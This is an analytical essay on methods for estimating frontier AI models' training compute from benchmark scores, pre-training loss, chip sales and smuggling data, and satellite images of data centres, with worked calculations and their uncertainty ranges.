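A curve fitted to older models is useful only if newer models still follow it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of open models and six benchmarks. They fitted a sigmoid to the upper edge of the scores instead of the average, so that 98% of models at each level of pre-training compute should score below the curve. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next.

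On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. Mathematics was the clear exception, because newer models kept scoring higher with the same compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the upper edge of scores on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, is about 54%.

The highest score that models have reached with a given amount of compute can help a regulator who suspects that a new model used more. A model that scores far above 54% probably took more than 10^24 FLOP, unless its developer trained it more efficiently than others had. A lower score doesn't rule out that much compute, since many developers use compute inefficiently.

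The stability is less impressive than it looks, though. Zhang and colleagues also tried a flat line that ignored compute, and its average error in coverage was 3.6 percentage points, against 2.2 for the sigmoid. A curve can therefore pass the test without a strong relationship to compute. The later periods were also only three months long. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, but their regression places all of this gain before mid-2024. The two studies can both be right if the curve shifted a lot in 2023 and then stayed stable for most of a year. Neither study gives much reason to expect that it has remained stable since.

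### Misjudging an efficient developer

Suppose a developer needs only a third of the compute that the reference models needed for any given score, and it trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. The model performs like a reference model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so on GPQA Diamond it scores 12 × log₁₀ 3, or 5.7, points higher than a reference model trained with 5 × 10^24. The estimator can't tell whether the extra points came from efficiency or from more compute, and reports 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which wrongly puts the developer above the threshold. A developer a third as efficient as the reference models could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP and appear to have used 6.7 × 10^24, which would wrongly put it below the threshold.

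Using more benchmarks makes this problem worse in one respect, because averaging reduces random error but not an advantage that shows up on every test. With a single benchmark and a scatter of 6 points, the 90% range around 1.5 × 10^25 runs from 2.3 × 10^24 to 10^26, which includes the true figure. With ten benchmarks whose errors are independent, the range narrows to between 8 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25, and the true figure falls outside it.

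A new model will usually have this kind of advantage over older ones, since training methods improve. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found is equivalent to about 3.5-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a slower rate in a cleaner experiment. They trained small models using combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold, so the rate may be different for frontier models.

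An estimator can correct for progress, but only roughly. If the reference models were two years old, the correction would be a factor of 3.5 at the slower rate of progress and 12 at the faster one. If data matters as much as Patel and Han found, the largest part of a company's advantage comes from its data, which outsiders rarely see.

### Scores raised by other means

Reinforcement learning causes the largest errors. OpenAI's o1 probably added less than 10% to GPT-4o's compute, but it scored 28 points higher on GPQA Diamond. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain implies about 215 times as much compute. Rapid gains have continued since o1. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

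It is hard to fix this problem by using reasoning models as the reference set, because few of them have published compute figures and their scores also depend on how long they reason before answering. Mertens and colleagues left them out for the second reason.

If a model was distilled from a larger one, its performance may partly reflect the compute used to train the larger model. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate Gemini 1.5 Pro. The August and September 2024 versions of Flash scored about 50% on GPQA Diamond, nearly level with Llama 3.1 405B, so inferring compute from the score would give Flash about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that Flash implicitly includes Pro's training compute, but the European Commission lets developers leave a teacher model's compute out of their count. An estimate could therefore accurately reflect the compute behind a model's abilities and still be far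 above the figure its developer lawfully declares.

Developers can also aim their training at the skills a benchmark tests. On MATH Level 5, Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro, and they suspect that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. Ho and colleagues found smaller differences of this kind between companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software engineering test than its overall capability predicted, while on a test involving images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. An estimator who relied on coding tests would overestimate Anthropic's compute relative to Google's. Test answers can also leak into training data, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in frontier models' scores on a 2025 mathematics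 competition.

Nearly all of these biases lead to overestimates of training compute, so a very high score is weaker evidence of a large training run than it was in 2023.

### Pre-training loss as an alternative

Many of these problems arise because a benchmark measures the finished product. Loss is a more direct signal because scaling laws describe it and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Leading companies rarely shared it until late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should use loss for shared safety standards. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and some objections to relying on the measure.

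Benchmark scores can improve from one model to the next while loss stays the same. According to Anthropic's figures, as given in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The identical losses suggest that pre-training hardly changed and that the improvement came afterwards. Someone who had only the scores would conclude instead that Anthropic had scaled up its training considerably between the first model and the third.

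Loss and Anthropic's index can rank two OpenAI models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the index (137 against 149). An estimator using loss would conclude that GPT-4.5 had more pre-training compute than o3, while one using the index would conclude that it had less. Loss is the better guide here, because o3's loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's.

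The same pattern holds outside these two companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved, so roughly half of the progress in that period came without a lower loss.

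Loss leaves out all the compute used for reinforcement learning, which may now exceed what a developer used for pre-training, and this limits its value for estimating total training compute. Better data and algorithms also lower loss, just as they raise benchmark scores. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Either a sudden growth in compute or a discovery that made training more efficient could produce this change. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress.

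OpenAI's curve gives only a very rough estimate of compute. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 about three times as much. If loss kept falling with compute at the same rate, Astra would have used 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Changing only that input, the top of the range gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Astra and the bottom gives 7 × 10^28. To do better, an outsider would need many more models with both a published loss and a known compute figure.

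### Why one company's loss can't be set against another's

Anthropic's models can't be added to OpenAI's curve to get more data, because the two companies' loss scales are not comparable. The first Claude model, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, while OpenAI's most advanced unreleased model of November 2026 has a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's. If the scales were the same, the 2023 Claude model would be far better at predicting text than anything OpenAI has built.

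One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently, and they usually report loss as an average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900 units. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 900, the averages are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind for the open models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it doesn't, even a comparison within one company could mislead.

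A model's loss also depends on the text used to test it. OpenAI measured its loss on material from its own codebase, and computer code is more predictable than most prose. A model trained on more code will also do better on it at the same total compute. This second effect may be small, since Ivanov got much the same results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. Still, for a fair comparison, every company would have to use the same passages and keep them out of its training data.

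Outsiders can't check the published losses, because companies normally give customers access only to the finished model, not the pre-trained one underneath. A developer with something to hide could also easily make its loss look worse. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training and adding a second training objective, neither of which need harm the model that emerges from reinforcement learning. Customers pay for a capable model rather than a low loss, so a developer that wanted outsiders to infer less compute from its benchmark scores would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

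## What do chip sales and shipments reveal about a developer's training runs?

Chip sales show roughly how much computing capacity a developer has, and so how large a training run it could have carried out, but they reveal much less about its actual runs. Unlike a benchmark score, this evidence doesn't depend on how efficiently the developer trains. Much of it comes from other companies' accounts, because publicly traded chipmakers and cloud companies have to report revenue and capital spending. Estimating a single model's training compute from those accounts takes several steps, each with its own assumptions, and the last steps are the least reliable.

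### From chips to operations

The calculation uses the European Commission's hardware-based formula, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the utilisation and the training time. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. In 16-bit arithmetic, that gives

C = 10^5 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP,

about three times California's threshold. At 30% utilisation the answer falls to 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50% it rises to 3.8 × 10^26. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit, so a run in that format would reach 6.2 × 10^26 at 40%. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and days, but neither the precision nor the utilisation, could therefore get anything from 2.3 × 10^26 to 7.7 × 10^26. The top of that range is unlikely, since developers who train in 8-bit usually keep some operations in 16-bit.

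Numerical precision can matter even more for older models. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits, and these details could change the compute estimate fourfold.

The usual utilisation range of 30–50% comes from large distributed training runs. Reinforcement learning probably achieves less, because the model spends much of the time writing its attempts, and its writing speed depends more on memory than on arithmetic. If half of a model's chip time went to reinforcement learning at 15% utilisation and the other half to pre-training at 40%, the average would be 27.5%, and a compute estimate based on 40% throughout would be about 45% too high.

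### From a chipmaker's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips but seldom says how many. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for computing hardware, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. In the year to January 2025, for example, this revenue was $102.3 billion. If 3% of it was software and cloud services and 80% of the rest came from H100s and the similar H200s, customers spent about $79 billion on those chips. At an average of $28,200 each, that is 2.8 million chips. Epoch AI's price range of $25,000 to $32,000 gives 2.5 to 3.2 million.

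Nvidia has given outsiders one good opportunity to check estimates of its chip shipments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. According to the project's changelog, the code behind the first estimate was using higher prices than intended. Correcting the mistake produced more chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so the researchers raised their price assumptions and ended up with almost the same total as before. The 15% error on Blackwell is therefore probably a better guide to the method's accuracy than the closer match on the earlier generation.

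Counting Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more guesswork. Broadcom, which oversees their production, reports its revenue from AI chips and networking together. Epoch AI takes the 65–70% that comes from custom chips, estimates how much of that Google paid, and divides by the price per chip. It estimates that price from the cost of making a chip and Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%, so uncertainty about the margin alone can change the chip count by a factor of 1.4.

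Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of its quarterly shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the company was also shipping more powerful chips. The quarter ended on 2 August (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of newly sold chips worldwide doubles about every nine months.

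The method can be badly wrong when there is no revenue figure to start from. Epoch AI first used evidence about data centres to estimate a total of 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed. For Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI combined other analysts' figures and estimated about 800,000 chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because the department counted only chips made entirely in China.

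Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's peak 8-bit speed, so they also overstate how useful a chip is for 16-bit training if it is unusually fast in 8-bit.

### From chips to their owners

Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers make up about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI relies on financial analysts to divide the total among them. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta, while the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. These estimates agree quite well on proportions, but neither covers most of 2025.

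For 2025, Epoch AI adjusted its estimates of buyers' shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to fit other evidence. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. The adjustment is sensible, but it means the spending figures can no longer serve as a check on the estimates. Owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately, mostly smaller cloud companies, hold about a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips.

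Google used to own nearly all TPUs. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying that the company delivered Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, in high volume to both Anthropic and Google that quarter. An unknown share of the 2 million H100-equivalents therefore went to Anthropic, and assigning them all to Google would overestimate Google's compute and underestimate Anthropic's. Broadcom also shipped OpenAI's first custom chip.

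Chips don't start running as soon as they are sold, either. Nvidia often sells to server makers first, and it can record the revenue weeks or months before the chips are running in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were in operation by then if installation takes one quarter, or only 12 million if it takes two.

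### From owners to the companies that rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. So the estimator needs some evidence of how much each one rents. One kind is spending:

chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours).

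Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses Anthropic's cloud spending to estimate how many chips it had access to. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests it was spending $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour for an H100-equivalent, that pays for about 209,000 of them, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000.

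Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its preferred method infers the number of chips from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed, while an estimate based on spending gives 1.64 million. The two estimates differed more at the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares five developers in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which merged with SpaceX.

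| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, millions (90% range) | Highest divided by lowest | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 1.7 | Which chips its disclosed power was running |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 2.5 | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 2.7 | Its share of Meta's chips |
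| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 1.3 | Chips outside its two main sites |

The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, even though their parent companies' chip purchases are fairly well known. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents many out. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, but that half includes running DeepMind's Gemini models for paying businesses. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at 32–67%. For Meta it uses 33–80%, a range it calls "vibe-sy".

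Anthropic's figure has a different weakness because it starts from a competitor's estimate. A leaked OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. The two figures could both be right if Anthropic expanded late in the year or rented cheaper chips, but OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

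Anthropic's more recent spending is a partial check on the estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic would raise its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. At 2025 contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, $3 billion a quarter pays for 0.86 to 1.05 million H100-equivalents. That is below the central estimate of 1.19 million for December but within its range.

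Capacity may not have doubled with spending, though, because rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. At those higher prices, $6 billion a quarter pays for 1.3 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic may have got fewer. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 provided most of the capacity in that deal, Anthropic was paying several times the usual rate.

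The estimates for the five developers in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably in operation. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, the five developers' share rises to about half, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta. The rest of the world's chips serve smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image generators and other uses, so global sales are of little use for estimating any one developer's compute without an estimate of its share.

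### Why the answer is a ceiling

Even a perfect count of a developer's chips would give only an upper limit on its training compute. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, but only if OpenAI used none of them to run ChatGPT or do research.

OpenAI's spending indicates roughly how far a real training run falls below the ceiling. The company spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025. About half went on serving users, which left roughly $8 billion for research and development. Its total research budget was $19 billion, but most of that paid for staff, data and other non-computing costs. At two dollars per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $8 billion pays for 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the whole training of GPT-5, the company's main model that year, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 1% of what the $8 billion could have bought.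 Even the top of the range worked out earlier for GPT-5, 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is only 6% of that amount.

Much of the difference is compute that went to research that never becomes a product. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research instead of final training runs, and that other developers show the same pattern. OpenAI also trained other models in 2025, including some it had yet to release. Small experiments may use chips less efficiently than a large run, in which case the budget bought fewer operations than this calculation assumes.

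The same gap appears at Meta, which published the number of chips it used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It trained the model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, and by the end of that year it owned between 500,000 and 800,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those arrived after the training had finished, but anyone who assumed that the model used even a quarter of Meta's chips would still have overestimated the number by a large factor.

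An estimator can try to work down from the ceiling to a single run's compute by guessing each remaining share. The table below does this for a hypothetical OpenAI run in mid-2025, when the company probably had about 820,000 H100-equivalents, the geometric mean of its totals for December 2024 and December 2025. All the ranges are assumptions, each meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

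| Input | Range | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available, H100-equivalents | 610,000–1,100,000 | 1.3 |
| Share used for research | 40–60% | 1.2 |
| Share of research chips used for the largest run | 5–50% | 3.2 |
| Length of the run | 60–120 days | 1.4 |
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 1.3 |

The midpoints give about 64,000 chips and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the errors are independent, the combined error factor is 3.6, which gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's GPT-5 estimate is at the bottom of that range. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the share of research chips used for the largest run, which no sales or shipping record can show. An exact count of OpenAI's chips would lower the error factor only from 3.6 to 3.5.

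The ceiling is more useful for small developers. At 40% utilisation, it takes about 3,250 H100s to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a regulator could safely ignore a company that had only a few hundred and trained for 90 days or less. The ceiling doesn't rule anything out for the largest developers. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, could pass the threshold in less than half a day if it used all its chips for one run.

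### Chips that the records miss

A ceiling on training compute holds only if the chip count is complete. The count is probably close to complete for American developers, which rent from a few large cloud companies. It is much less complete for China, where US export controls have banned the sale of most advanced chips since 2022 and smugglers have supplied some of the demand.

Trade statistics provide one sign of chip smuggling into China. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The servers were priced at $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI hardware. Epoch AI's economists consider the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling, but not proof of it. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent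 reasons. For example, if a dealer in Singapore buys Malaysian servers and resells them to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore and China an import from Malaysia. At $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy about 90,000 H100s.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced individual shipments of Nvidia chips and identified 50 that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap.

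Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two other ways. One starts from court cases and press investigations of chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains. These chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases. In one, US prosecutors charged a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres.

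Epoch AI accounts for undetected smuggling by dividing the number of detected chips by an assumed detection rate, which is the weakest step in the estimate. It assumes a rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of 350,000 at the highest rate and 2.8 million at the lowest.

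The second way is to multiply the number of dealers in China by how many chips each one sells. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other estimates are similar but not independent, because Epoch AI's dealer calculation and an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk both draw on earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The 90,000 chips suggested by the Malaysian trade gap can't simply be added to the 660,000, since some of them are probably the same chips.

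An estimate of China's computing capacity based only on legal sales and Chinese production would miss 660,000 H100-equivalents. That is around a third of the country's total, though only about 3% of the chips sold worldwide.

Import data by country also doesn't show who uses the chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, but a developer can train abroad. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, built AI models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home. Import data counts those chips as Malaysian, even if they were used only to train a Chinese model. Renting chips abroad was generally legal under US export controls in early 2026, so a developer had less need to smuggle them.

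Small shipments matter more as the threshold falls. Fortune describes another case in which smugglers sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. A training run of that size would be far below the thresholds in European and Californian law, but MIRI's draft treaty would require a developer to declare it. In a year, the same chips could reach 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty would prohibit.

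## What can satellite images and building permits show?

Satellite images show roughly how much electricity the computers in a large data centre could use. From that, an estimator can work out how many chips the site could hold and the largest training run it could support. The power estimate is usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Permits and utility filings show a company's plans and sometimes give exact counts of its equipment. Together, these sources help show where chips are, while sales figures only show who owns them. The images and filings don't show whether the chips are training a model, and often don't show which company is using them.

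### Following a site from bare ground

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centres, explains how researchers find and measure a site. They usually start with a company announcement, a news report or another database. If they know only the county, they search it on Google Earth and in images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which are free and frequent but too coarse to show much beyond cleared land and new roofs. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised them because Amazon had put up similar ones in Indiana.

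From above, the equipment outside a data centre distinguishes it from a similar-looking warehouse or factory. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units, boxes with fans on top, usually stand on the roof or beside the building. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power, and a substation connects the site to the grid.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives more detailed advice on reading the images. Backup generators have no fans. Cooling towers have a few fans, each several feet across, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones that are clear only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel. A big building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. These patterns vary between countries. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations may be indoors because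 of the heat. Images taken during construction, before the roof covers the foundations, are also useful because the foundations can show how many rows of servers a building will hold. A recent, sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

At SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. An image from 8 September shows 121 air-cooled chillers. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, gives a similar count of 119 on 22 August. By 19 October the gas turbines that power the site looked connected, with little construction going on around them, and Epoch AI concluded that the first group of chips was running. The turbines stand across the state border in Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy plant, so an analyst who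 looked only at the grounds in Memphis would have missed them. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data centre.

SpaceXAI then added more chillers and several arrays of much larger fans. By mid-June 2026, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 946 megawatts (MW).

Dated images can also expose a false announcement. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that a satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists found a similar case at Khazna Data Centers' 100 MW site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna stated on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked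 incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

### From fans to FLOP

To turn a picture into a power figure, Epoch AI uses a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit and features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space. The estimator then counts the units:

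IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead exists because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 chillers, which could support about 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each.

Epoch AI calculates a facility's total power capacity by multiplying its IT power by its peak "power usage effectiveness", or PUE. It normally assumes a PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. With a PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power gives a total of about 1,320 MW. Using total capacity instead of IT power to estimate the number of chips would make the estimate 40% too high.

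The number of chips is

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, multiplying the two overheads gives 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,200 watts needs about 2,090 watts of IT power. A supply of 946 MW is therefore enough for 453,000 of these chips, or 388,000 if they are the newer GB300 version, rated at 1,400 watts. SpaceX's IPO filing describes about 440,000 GB200 and GB300 chips in total.

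Each of them can perform about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or 2.5 times as many as an H100. Epoch AI estimates a total of 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, equal to 1.11 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, the largest run the site could do in 90 days is

C = (2.2 × 10^21) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

The figure would be about half that in 16-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2 would pass California's threshold of 10^26 in 32 hours if it trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation. The site has kept growing, and by the end of November 2026 Epoch AI listed it at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which raises the 90-day ceiling to 9.1 × 10^27.

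Epoch AI calculated the 946 MW from SpaceX's filing, not by counting fans. The filing describes three stages with a total of about 830 MW of server power, which Epoch AI multiplied by 1.14. The cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. An estimate from images of the cooling equipment alone would have been about 10% lower than 946 MW. That is a good result, but Epoch AI's analysts had already seen the company's numbers when they made the comparison.

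The ceiling also assumes that every chip at the site can work on the same run. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. A developer might also spread a run over several sites, in which case no single site's ceiling would apply.

### How far off the cooling model can be

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Actual errors have been smaller. Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it compared the model's results with a different reference, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, and they fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI's analysis also suggests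 that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% are within a factor of about 1.5.

Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data, though, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. The 77–118% range therefore describes sites used to tune the model, and errors at other sites could be larger.

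Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides one of the closest matches between predicted and permitted cooling capacity. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons per minute. The permitted capacity is therefore 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the estimate.

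This match tests only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at 79 MW, far below what 210.5 MW of cooling could support. Spare towers, or towers sized for the hottest days, may explain part of the gap. An estimator who assumed that Google had installed only the cooling it needed would have overestimated IT power by a factor of more than two.

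Epoch AI compared six figures for the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some reported directly and others calculated with its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that this is 103 MW of IT power per building, the same figure that the site's builder, Crusoe, had reported earlier. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the total power per building is 144 MW. The agreement supports the estimate for the site but is weak evidence for the cooling model, since Epoch AI already had Crusoe's figure when it chose 147.

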